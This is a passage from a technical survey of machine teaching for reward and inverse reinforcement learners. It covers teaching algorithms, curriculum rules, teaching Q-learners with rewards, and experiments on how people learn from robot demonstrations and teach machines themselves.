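Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the omniscient teacher brings the learner's return to within ε of the teacher's after a number of demonstrations that grows with log(1/ε). The learner's reward model must be able to express nearly optimal behaviour, and the available demonstrations must be "rich", meaning that at every step one of them moves the weights almost straight toward w*. This second condition is very strict. One example has four features, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1, a learning rate of 1 and demonstrations that each close at least a tenth of the gap to w*. The sideways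 part of each gradient can then be no longer than about 10⁻¹⁰, even with a loose step in the proof tightened. A finite environment will rarely offer such demonstrations, so the theorem is better read as describing an ideal case. The evidence that the method works elsewhere comes from experiments.

The experiments use a simulated road with 40 lanes of eight types. Each lane has 20 cells. Some lanes have other cars, stones, grass or pedestrians, and some include a carpool lane. The penalty is 10 for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for hitting a car and 0.5 for driving on grass. The learner had already trained on four of the lane types and still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the carpool lane. The results are averages over 10 runs.

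Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a "blackbox" teacher, which doesn't know how the learner updates and observes only how it drives. This teacher demonstrates where the learner's expected return under the true reward differs most from the demonstration's. The omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, but the blackbox teacher was still much faster than one that picked demonstrations at random. On the carpool lanes, the blackbox teacher's learner came closer to the teacher's return than the omniscient teacher's learner did, because the blackbox teacher targeted lost return directly.

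However, the blackbox teacher got its information from many test drives, which the count of demonstrations does not include. After every five demonstrations, it had the learner drive five times from each starting cell, for a total of 200 test drives each time.

Targeting the learner's largest mistake can also fail when the learner is unable to correct it. In a second experiment, the teacher liked the carpool lane except when police were present, a preference that the learner's linear reward could not represent. The blackbox teacher kept demonstrating that lane type, but the learner made no progress on it and did worse overall than with random demonstrations. When the learner had a more flexible reward function, the blackbox teacher was again much faster than random teaching.

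### Ranking demonstrations by difficulty

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, propose a rule that needs neither the learner's update rule nor the true reward. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as one divided by the probability that the agent would take all the demonstrated actions:

Ψ(ξ) = 1 / Π π(a | s)

The teacher picks the demonstration with the largest ratio of the learner's difficulty to the teacher's, Ψ_L(ξ) / Ψ_E(ξ). This favours behaviour that is easy for the teacher and that the learner would be unlikely to produce.

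On the six-cell grid, the teacher almost always avoids the grey cell, so the teacher's difficulty is about 1 for every start. The learner with equal weights takes the detour from the top right corner with probability 0.2, which gives a ratio of 5. The ratio is 2 for the bottom middle cell and 1 for the bottom left. Under the rule, the first demonstration therefore starts in the top right corner, as it does with the omniscient teacher. After that demonstration, the ratio for the top right corner falls to 1.03, while the bottom middle cell's is 1.10, so the second demonstration starts in the bottom middle.

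An ordinary curriculum runs from easy to hard on a single scale. Here the most difficult demonstration for the learner can come first, and the teacher can return to a task that the learner has begun to forget. This differs from Liu and colleagues' easy-first pattern because their preference for easy examples comes from the term η²‖g‖². Yengera and colleagues assume a learning rate small enough to ignore that term, which leaves only usefulness. For demonstrations with the same start, in a deterministic environment without discounting, the logarithm of the ratio equals the usefulness plus a constant. The constant differs between starts, so the ratio is only a rough guide to which start is best.

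Yengera and colleagues also state that their rule needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, like the omniscient teacher, but their proof does not establish this for a learner who needs teaching. The proof treats the learner's feature counts as an error and requires a learning rate so small that the conditions can hold only if the learner starts within ε²/4 of the target. For any ε below 4, that learner is already close enough before teaching begins. Assuming rich demonstrations in Kamalaruban and colleagues' sense would repair the argument, but that condition is very strict.

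The experimental results are better. On 40 simulated roads with a nonlinear reward, averaged over 10 runs, the ratio rule outperformed the omniscient teacher and roughly matched the blackbox teacher. It also consistently beat random demonstrations, either difficulty score used alone, and SCOT, the set-cover algorithm. The comparison with SCOT was not quite fair, because SCOT computes the smallest set of demonstrations for a learner who absorbs each constraint at once, whereas this learner updates a little at a time. After SCOT's set ran out, the teacher continued with random demonstrations.

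The learner can also use the rule without a teacher if a formula for the task replaces the teacher's difficulty. Yengera and colleagues trained a neural network to find short paths on 16,900 small maps and to plan round trips on 6,000. On both tasks, the network improved faster with the rule than with maps in random order. Ranking by the learner's difficulty alone worked about as well, so that part of the rule may provide most of the benefit here.

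Both adaptive rules for reward learners need a good estimate of the learner's policy. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) let the teacher see only the learner's trajectories from starting states the teacher selects. The teacher uses active learning to choose informative starting states, applies IRL to the trajectories to infer the learner's policy, and then picks a demonstration by the difficulty ratio. Zayanov and colleagues found this effective in the driving simulation.

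*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studies a teacher that uses comparisons between trajectories. Because the teacher knows the answers, it can choose comparisons that rule out more reward functions than the learner's own questions would, but it has to rely on its own model of what the learner believes. The learner therefore helps by sending back an "understanding statement", a ranked pair of trajectories that conveys its current belief. Choosing that pair is a small machine-teaching problem in which the learner teaches the teacher.

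### When the learner asks the questions

Sometimes the teacher can't choose the examples. A recommendation system, for instance, selects the items, and the user can only say whether each one is relevant. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) treats the user's answers as the teacher's actions in a Markov decision process. The state is the history of questions and answers, and the learner's way of choosing its next question determines the transitions.

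The best answer may then be false. In one example, the learner asks about an option with a low chance of reward. A literal teacher would probably say no, but a teacher who plans ahead says yes, because that makes the learner more likely to ask next about options near the best one.

A learner that expects such planning can get more out of each answer. Suppose the learner asks about one of two unrelated options. If it takes the answer literally, it learns only about that option and must ask about each several times. If it knows that the teacher is steering it toward the better option, "yes" means "stay with this one" and "no" means "try the other", so one answer is enough. The learner interprets the answers by running IRL on the teacher, using the Boltzmann model for the teacher's choice of answer.

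Peltola and colleagues tested this on a search for a target word among 100 words, with 30 questions and 100 repetitions. Planned answers helped even a learner that took them literally, and helped more when the learner expected planning. Planning three or four questions ahead helped further. But when the teacher answered literally, a learner that expected planning did markedly worse than one that took the answers at face value. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher and estimated the mix avoided most of this loss. BIO-IRL runs a similar risk, and *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) warns that a mismatch between assumed and actual teaching can remove the benefit.

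Ten students and researchers then acted as the teacher for 20 target words each. The system found relevant words faster when it allowed for the teacher planning their answers than when it took every answer literally, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. This suggests that people do steer such systems, though the sample was small and the participants knew they were supposed to help the system find the word quickly.

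### Teaching by reward and punishment

A dog trainer can't demonstrate how to fetch a ball by mouth, but can teach it with treats. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) study how many steps this kind of teaching takes in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) for every state and action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but explores another one with probability q. After each step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took. The teacher sees all the estimates, chooses the rewards and stops when the agent has learned the target policy.

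The answer depends on what else the teacher controls. In the table, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. H is the length of an episode, after which the agent returns to the start. D is the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach, and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The last column uses S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, D = 10, q = 0.1 and p = 0.5.

| The teacher also controls | Worst-case number of steps | Example |
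|---|---|---|
| States and the agent's actions | S | 100 |
| States | S(A − 1) | 300 |
| Which of the possible next states occurs | order of SAH / (1 − q)^D | at most 34,000 |
| Nothing | order of SAH / (p(1 − q))^D | at most 35 million |

The factor A − 1 arises because the correct action may have the lowest estimate in its state. If the agent never explores, it then tries each of the other actions first, and the teacher has to punish them one by one. Exploration may lead the agent to the right action early, but it doesn't improve the worst case, because the agent may instead waste a visit on an action that the teacher has already punished.

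The exponential factor comes from having to walk the agent to a distant state. In the hardest case, that state lies at the end of a corridor of D steps, and any wrong move wastes the rest of the episode. An agent that explores reaches it with probability (1 − q)^D. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first teaches the agent a route to a state, then teaches the correct action there. It orders the states so that later routes don't pass through those it has already taught. If the agent never explores and the teacher can pick among the possible next states, the exponential factor disappears. Exploration, which a Q-learner normally needs to learn by itself, makes the agent harder to teach.

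These counts assume that one reward can push an action to the top or bottom of the ranking. A teacher limited to rewards between 0 and 1 may need several visits to make the same change. Finding the shortest lesson for a particular environment and agent is NP-hard.

With demonstrations, the learner doesn't have to walk through the environment or try wrong actions. A teacher who can show the right action in any state needs S demonstrations. A teacher who has to follow the environment's transitions can teach a policy that loses at most δ in on the order of SH²/δ steps, regardless of the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that demonstration is more efficient than reward, although the SH²/δ bound allows a small loss and their bound for rewards does not.

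The two methods also teach different things. The trainer gives rewards only to change the estimates, so the rewards need not resemble what the trainer values. An agent that has learned in this way to walk around the grey cell has not learned how bad grey is, so it has no basis for deciding what to do if someone blocks the detour.

### When adapting to the learner helps

Observing the learner helps only if the teacher could not have predicted what it would see. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, point out that Liu and colleagues' learner follows a fixed rule. A teacher who knows the rule and the starting weights can simulate the lesson and plan the sequence of examples beforehand. Kamalaruban and colleagues' omniscient teacher can do the same because it knows the learner, but their blackbox teacher lacks that knowledge and has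 to observe. With Q-learning, a teacher who controls the agent's actions can plan everything in advance, but if the agent explores at random, the teacher has to see what it did.

Even then, occasional checks may be enough. Yengera and colleagues found that a teacher that saw the learner's exact policy only once every 40 demonstrations did about as well as one that saw it every time.

Chen and colleagues prove that adapting to a version-space learner takes as many examples as choosing them all in advance if the learner picks arbitrarily among the consistent hypotheses or ranks them in a fixed order. Adapting can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis and include ties, so that the teacher can't predict which hypothesis the learner will choose next.

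The main example is a grid on which the target is one rectangle or two. Each example shows whether a cell lies inside the target. The learner makes the smallest change to its guess that fits the examples, and is reluctant to change the number of rectangles. People behave similarly. Among participants who had drawn two rectangles and then saw cells that one rectangle could also explain, 89% kept two. When the learner starts with two rectangles and the target has one, the adaptive teacher's advantage grows almost in proportion to the number of cells in the learner's first guess.

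Chen and colleagues then taught 200 people on an 8-by-8 grid, comparing an adaptive teacher with a greedy set-cover teacher and a random one. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than either. Most of the gain over set cover came from people who started out believing there were two rectangles and had to learn that there was only one. A set-cover teacher has to rule out a second rectangle in every cell where one could be, much as a teacher of the empty set has to rule out every singleton. The adaptive teacher only has to rule out the second rectangle that the learner has in mind. When the target had two rectangles, at most 12 examples were enough to fix the position of both, and the set-cover teacher did nearly as well as the adaptive one.

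## Teaching people what a robot is trying to do

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people learned where rectangles lay on a grid. People can also infer a robot's reward function from its demonstrations. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, would like to know in advance whether the car tends to brake and merge behind other vehicles or to speed up and cut in front.

Teaching theory fits this situation unusually well because a robot, unlike most human teachers, has its reward weights as numbers and can compute a teaching set from them. It could also just display the weights, but people may find it hard to predict the robot's behavior from a list of numbers. The theory also requires knowing how the learner draws inferences, which isn't known for people as it would be for a learner someone had designed.

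### Driving examples for a passenger

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used examples to teach a simulated car's driving style. The car's reward function had five features, including closeness to another car, acceleration and turning. Each example showed the car's optimal trajectory in one of 21,216 possible highway situations. A greedy algorithm picked the examples that most increased the probability a modelled learner would give to the true reward weights.

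An exact learner drops every reward under which the demonstrated trajectory is less than perfectly optimal. For this learner the algorithm picked just one example, a situation in which every other candidate reward would have led to an at least slightly different trajectory. People may not notice such slight differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled learners who keep a candidate reward if its best trajectory is close enough to the one they saw. They tried three measures of closeness:

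- how much reward the demonstrated trajectory loses under the candidate reward
- how far apart the two trajectories are on the road
- whether the two trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car.

The first two measures can give different answers on the six-cell grid. Suppose a person thinks grey's weight might be −2, with white's fixed at −1. Under those weights, the agent should cross the grey cell from the top right corner, and walking around it loses about 0.5 in reward. A person who compares rewards may overlook such a small loss and keep −2 as a possibility, while one who compares routes can see that the agent walked around the grey cell and rule out −2.

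After excluding inattentive participants, Huang and colleagues had results from 161 people. Each person watched the examples chosen for one type of learner. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style. Their score was their confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if they picked wrongly.

People learned best from examples chosen for a learner who compares positions on the road and rules out any candidate reward function beyond a threshold. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five approximate models after seeing the scores, then tested it on the same data. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, although they provided more examples.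 The models that measured lost reward did worst, though the differences between the three measures were not significant (p = 0.07). One of these models is essentially the Boltzmann model applied to whole trajectories, so the usual model of a noisy demonstrator may describe a human observer poorly.

Another group watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations. People shown the best computed examples did better than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and people shown the exact learner's single example appeared to do worse. In simulations, an exact learner found the right reward from any of these sets, including the random one.

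People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to treat that one example as a general habit and expect the car always to merge in front. They scored worse on merging than people who had seen no merging at all. An exact version-space learner would never make this mistake, because a true example can't make its predictions worse.

Huang and colleagues therefore had the algorithm add examples until it had covered every strategy. The examples chosen with the best approximate model of the learner then significantly outperformed the random examples (p = 0.049, without a correction for multiple comparisons). One random example of each strategy did not, which suggests that both the coverage and the model of the learner helped.

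### When the most informative examples are hard to learn from

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested SCOT's demonstrations on people and tried to make them easier to follow. Only the ratios between reward weights matter, so each possible reward can be represented as a point on a sphere. A demonstration's constraints limit the reward to a region of that sphere, called its behavioural equivalence class, and the smaller the region's area, the more informative the demonstration.

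On the six-cell grid, SCOT would show only the most informative demonstration, the one from the top right corner. Lee and colleagues suspected that people would need easier ones first, which educators call scaffolding. Their method sorts the possible demonstrations by area, takes some from the high, medium and low ranges, and shows them in order of increasing information. It also gives priority to simple pictures, and to consecutive pictures that differ in as few details as possible, so the viewer can see which change made the robot behave differently.

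Participants learned three small grid tasks. In one, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. After the demonstrations, they had to predict the robot's best route on six new maps.

The first study compared three levels of information, with 18 people at each level and two or three demonstrations per task.

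| Demonstrations | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Low information | 67% |
| Medium information | 65% |
| Maximum information (SCOT) | 61% |

The differences were not significant, and the groups were too small to show that SCOT's demonstrations were worse. But these demonstrations had no visible advantage, and people rated them as the least informative. A likely reason is that the most informative choices are close calls. To see why the robot preferred one route in a close call, a person has to add up the cost of both routes accurately, and a rough estimate isn't enough.

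A second study, with 108 people and five demonstrations per task, tested the two changes. Showing demonstrations from easy to hard gave nearly the same overall results as showing them from hard to easy, or showing only highly informative ones. On the hardest maps, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who went from easy to hard. Clear pictures also helped on these maps. People who saw simple, similar pictures got 45% right, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, dissimilar ones. No group averaged above 50% on the hardest maps, although the five demonstrations should have been enough for an ideal learner to infer everything it could about the weights.

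The area measure predicted which maps people would find difficult. Across both studies, they got 89% right on maps where many different rewards lead to the correct route, and 36% where few do. A rough idea of the weights is enough to answer the first kind correctly. The area was therefore a good measure of how precisely a person must know the reward to predict a route, but it didn't work well for estimating how much they would learn from watching that route.

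### The alternatives a person has in mind

One explanation is that people compare the demonstration with different alternatives than half-space constraints do. A half-space constraint compares the robot's action with one other action followed by optimal behaviour. In the delivery task, that alternative can be a path that avoids the mud at first and crosses it later, which no reward in that task would make optimal. A person is more likely to imagine what a robot with other priorities would do from start to finish.

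*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. A viewer learns that mud carries a penalty, but not how large it is. On the next map, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. The viewer may expect another detour, but the robot goes straight through because its penalty for mud is only three times its penalty for a step. From this surprise, the viewer learns an upper limit on the mud penalty.

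Their new method samples rewards that the viewer might still believe, works out the route each one predicts, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also selects demonstrations based on what the user currently believes.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with their earlier one, using results from 212 people. Both methods left the same area of possible weights by the end of the lesson, so an ideal learner would have learned the same amount from either. But people's share of correct predictions rose from 37% to 44% on the hardest maps with the new method, and fell from 90% to 83% on the easiest. The overall difference was not significant, and people reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have been too far from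 what viewers expected.

### People who imitate instead

Some people may predict what an agent will do by finding the most similar situation they have seen and assuming it will do the same again, without inferring a reward. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) computed separate lessons for these imitators and for IRL learners, using a version of SCOT for the latter. They tested the lessons on simulated learners and on 147 people in two tasks: a coloured grid and a simulation of HIV treatment in which an agent chooses drugs based on six blood measurements.

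| Task and lesson | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, for imitators | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, for IRL learners | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, for imitators | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, for IRL learners | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation and only one described inferring what the agent wanted. They did significantly better with the lesson for imitators. On the grid, most descriptions were too vague to classify, but more described IRL than imitation. The choice of lesson made no difference there. Those who described IRL predicted the agent's action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation.

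Lage and colleagues chose test questions on which each simulated learner did much better with the lesson designed for it, so the table exaggerates how much the choice of lesson affects simulated learners in general. The HIV result is the clearest evidence that, for people, the best set of demonstrations depends on how the learner infers. SCOT guarantees that its demonstrations convey the equivalence class, but this helps little if the learner never tries to infer a reward.

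The task and the instructions probably influence which method people use. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, more of the classifiable comments resembled IRL than imitation, but the tutorials had told people which features earned rewards. Comments resembling IRL were much more common in the study with five demonstrations than in the one with two or three. Very short lessons may therefore encourage imitation, which would make them the least suitable for teaching people who are assumed to use IRL.

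### Tests, wrong answers and questions

A robot that can't be sure what a person will infer from its demonstrations can test what they have understood. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) divided the demonstrations into short lessons, each followed by a test. A person who answered wrongly was shown the correct route and another demonstration of the point they had missed, then took further tests until they got it right. The robot kept a sample of the reward functions the person might think it had, and updated the sample after every demonstration and answer. It made reward functions that contradicted the evidence less probable but didn't rule them out, because people can forget or misunderstand demonstrations.

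Each of the three groups had 68 people. Those with the full cycle lost an average of 0.24 in reward on the final test, 43% less than the 0.42 lost by those who only watched demonstrations selected in advance. People who took tests and saw the correct answers, but got no extra demonstrations, lost 0.29, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Most of the gain came from the harder of the two tasks.

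The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, but people who struggled in the full cycle could receive more. They also practised predicting routes, which was the skill the final test required. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra practice rather than better-chosen demonstrations.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) added wrong routes to the correct demonstrations. Participants had to explain what was wrong with a route and then correct it. Most of the wrong routes were common mistakes by participants in the 2024 study. An exact IRL learner gains nothing from seeing a wrong route alongside the correct one, because it already compares the correct route with every alternative. A person who considers only a few alternatives could benefit from being shown a relevant one.

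Narayan compared this method with two others, in which people predicted the route themselves, either with or without explaining their answer. The study had 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes, lost reward, perceived understanding or effort. Between the two tests, the average number of correct routes rose slightly in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that did not. Narayan takes this trend as a sign of better retention, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

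The study was too small to rule out a benefit, and Narayan estimates that a similar one would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The conditions also differed only mildly, because anyone who answered wrongly saw their own route next to the correct one, and so saw a wrong example anyway. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and they generally did better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal.

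People can also choose examples for themselves. In theory, a teacher who knows the reward never needs more examples than a learner who asks questions, but this assumes that the teacher knows how the learner infers the reward from examples. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let 24 people see up to 25 examples for each of three simulated robots. Each example showed what the robot does in one state. Huang and colleagues' method chose all the examples for one robot, the participants chose them all for another, and for the third they could combine their own choices with computed ones.

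With the combined method, people predicted the recycling robot's actions correctly 90% of the time, compared with 68% when Huang and colleagues' method chose every example. But only eight people used each method with each robot, and across all three robots the method had no significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17). The combined method also used a different algorithm for its computed examples, so letting participants choose some examples may not explain the whole difference. People who chose every example did about as well as people who used the combined method, even though they started without knowing what the robot was trying to do.

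## How human teachers compare with optimal teaching sets

People who teach a machine rarely find the smallest teaching set, even when it has only two examples. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building to a toothbrush, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot cards and told it the label for each, using as few cards as they thought necessary. If the robot knows that only the position on the ruler matters, this is the threshold task, and the two cards closest to the person's own boundary, one on each side, are enough.

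None of the 31 participants started at the boundary between graspable and non-graspable objects. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with another object away from the boundary. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples. The average lesson had about eight cards and the longest had 15. The robot did not learn and only followed movement with its gaze, so it gave participants no sign of when to stop.

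Khan and colleagues classified 14 people as starting at the extremes and working inward from both sides, 14 as moving along the ruler from one end, and three as showing only graspable objects. The last three were all among the 16 people who could explain the idea in their own words; the other 15 could say only the labels. Khan and colleagues report that the two groups differed significantly in how many people showed only graspable objects (p = 0.04), but an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.23.

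### Why clear examples can come first

Khan and colleagues suggest that people expect a learner to notice many features of an object, as they do themselves. Suppose there are d features, each between 0 and 1, and only the first matters, with its threshold at 1/2. The learner attends to one feature at a time. It picks a threshold rule at random from those that fit the examples and keeps it until an example contradicts it. The teacher gives a positive example with first feature a and a negative one with first feature b. The rules that fit then fill an interval of length a − b in the first feature, and intervals of total length c in the others. The learner's expected error is

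[(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

With ten features, c is 3 on average. Two examples right at the boundary leave almost no rules about the first feature, so the learner will almost certainly pick a rule about an irrelevant feature and be wrong half the time. Two examples at the extremes lower the error to 44%, and the best choice, a = 0.94 and b = 0.06, is hardly better. With only one feature, c is zero, and the boundary pair leaves no error while the extreme pair leaves 25%.

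Under the same formula, a teacher would then move inward, because an irrelevant feature remains a candidate only if it happens to separate the positive examples from the negative ones, which soon becomes unlikely. After four examples of each kind, the expected value of c has fallen to 0.03, and the best pair lies at 0.39 and 0.61.

This account makes the extreme strategy reasonable for a learner who doesn't know which features matter, but it doesn't explain why 14 people went along the ruler from one end. Khan and colleagues also developed the account after seeing the data. It predicts that people will start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features, but they left testing this prediction to later experiments.

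### Teaching rules with several features

*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) used a task with explicit features, in which 24 people taught a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Three of the six features matter, so Goldman and Kearns's method for teaching conjunctions gives an optimal set of five examples. Only six people narrowed the robot's hypotheses to one, and they used an average of 10.7 examples. Almost everyone began with a positive example, but only two people gave a second one that changed all the irrelevant features. About a third of the negative examples were as informative as possible.

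The robot could classify objects correctly without exact identification, because it took a vote among the hypotheses it had left. Fourteen of the 24 people taught it well enough to classify every object correctly.

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) ran four experiments to test whether instructions help people teach. In the first, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Half received the optimal procedure as a list of steps. Of these 80 people, 41 gave examples that identified the concept exactly, and 17 of them used the fewest possible examples. Among the 80 who taught without the steps, 17 identified the concept and only one used the fewest examples. After as many examples as an optimal lesson needs, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly with guided teaching and 39% with unguided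 teaching. The robot answered only when all its remaining hypotheses agreed, so most of its failures were cases where it gave no answer.

The second experiment replaced the steps with a rule of thumb: make the positive examples as varied as possible and the negative examples near misses. This helped, but less than the steps did, and some people were unsure how many faces to show. The third and fourth experiments used the same rule for learners that label each new item like the most similar example they have seen. When people picked pictures to teach a learner to tell polar bears from other animals, guidance made the learner significantly more accurate after five examples, though both groups' learners ended close to perfect. When people drew mouse gestures, guided teachers trained significantly more accurate learners and spent less time on average.

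### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Cakmak and Lopes made the most direct comparison for demonstrations by giving their navigation maps to 80 people. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from it, so the experiment tested only the choice of starting point. People gave one demonstration for the two terrain tasks, but could give several for the tasks with two goals, as long as they used as few as possible.

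Half of them also read a short explanation of what makes a path informative, with advice to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternative routes are also good. The table gives the number of optimal teachers in each group of ten and the share of possible reward weights that remained after the lesson.

| Task | Optimal, unguided | Optimal, guided | Weights left, unguided | Weights left, guided | Weights left, algorithm | p |
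|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two terrains, equal cost | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2. Two terrains, dark costs ten times as much | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | < 0.05 |
| 3. Two goals of equal value | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4. Two goals, one worth twice as much | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

The p-values compare the weights left by unguided and guided teachers. The paper's text gives Task 3 as the only significant result, but its table marks Task 2. The table's test statistics support Task 2, so this report follows the table.

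Across the four tasks, 5 of the 40 unguided people taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 guided people. If guidance had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The results for individual tasks are less certain, because each task had only ten people per group and Cakmak and Lopes did not correct for running four tests.

The gap is largest in Task 2, where the average unguided demonstration ruled out no more of the weights than a single half-space constraint, which leaves 50% of them. Some people assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the goal. Counting only optimal teachers understates how well some of the others did. Three guided people in Task 2 missed the best square but started where the path still passed the critical junction between the long light route and the short dark one.

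The few teachers who succeeded without help seem to have understood the problem. One wrote, "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible." The share of reward weights left is only a rough guide to how well the learner would act.

### Showing and doing

People do change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a demonstrator who chooses a trajectory ξ with a probability that depends on what an observer would infer from it:

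P_show(ξ | R) ∝ P_observer(R | ξ)^α

The observer in this formula runs ordinary Bayesian IRL and assumes the demonstrator is only pursuing the reward R. The parameter α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative trajectories.

An example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the formula. A robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a person who is just going somewhere takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, they always take the pavement. An observer who starts with even odds would put the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3 after seeing someone use the pavement, and at 1 after seeing someone cross the grass. A demonstrator who knows that grass is allowed therefore crosses it with probability 3/4 at α = 1 and 9/10 at α = 2.

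In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. Two of the goals came up three times each, and on those trials one way of entering the goal made the destination clearer. People showing a partner used it on an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. Those showing a partner also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

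In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or make the player lose two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. The showing group visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes walked in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. A loop over orange tiles is good evidence that orange is safe, because a person would have no reason to keep losing points.

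Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, which does not account for demonstrators trying to teach. It inferred rewards closer to the true ones from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. Showing did not lose the demonstrators points, since safe tiles carried no penalty and both groups earned about the same number. People might show less if every extra step carried a penalty.

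A loop that delays the goal is not optimal if later rewards count for less, so SCOT would never choose such a demonstration, and the learner has to expect some noise, as with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' instructive detours.

These results are consistent with Cakmak and Lopes's. Ho and colleagues found that people who were teaching were more informative than people who were merely acting, while Cakmak and Lopes found that people were less efficient than a computed optimum. Neither experiment made both comparisons, so they do not show how far teaching moves people from ordinary behaviour towards the optimum.

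The demonstrators may also have had more than one aim. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) distinguish goals in the world from goals about an observer's beliefs. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, but he also wants the shoes tied. A computed teaching set is chosen only to teach.

### Why people fall short of the optimum

One explanation is that people have the wrong learner in mind. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people teaching faces often changed one irrelevant feature at a time. A human learner might find this easier to follow, but a version-space learner can process all the changes at once. In the polar bear task, guided teachers often chose a picture of a panda as a near miss, but the learner compared only colours and so did not classify the two animals as similar.

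The teacher and learner may also perceive the task differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports that this mismatch harms teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations are less likely to convey nuanced information.

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested the explanation with human learners. Twenty teachers knew that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on it, whatever other blocks are there. They gave 8.2 examples on average and rated their confidence at 6 out of 7. Ten new people then learned from each teacher's examples. Only half of these 200 learners made at most one mistake in 31 questions about the machine's behaviour. Some learners thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the blocks had to spell a word.

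A second group of 200 learners saw the same examples after learning about two similar machines that also responded to particular blocks. They answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with about 85% in the first group, and 75% of the learners described the rule correctly, compared with 52% in the first group. The teachers apparently had not considered how many kinds of rule a newcomer might find plausible.

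Aboody and colleagues conclude that the examples themselves were good, but results from their own model suggest that this is only partly true. An ideal learner who considered 30 simple rules could identify the right one from the examples of 15 teachers, but with 120 rules it could do so for only five. Yet three examples are enough to identify the right rule among all those that combine blocks with "and" and "or". The teacher shows that B and E together, with no other blocks, turn the machine on, that all the blocks except B leave it off, and that all the blocks except E leave it off. Adding a block can never turn the machine off under such rules, so these three examples determine what every other combination does. Most teachers gave more than three examples and still failed to rule out several of the incorrect rules.

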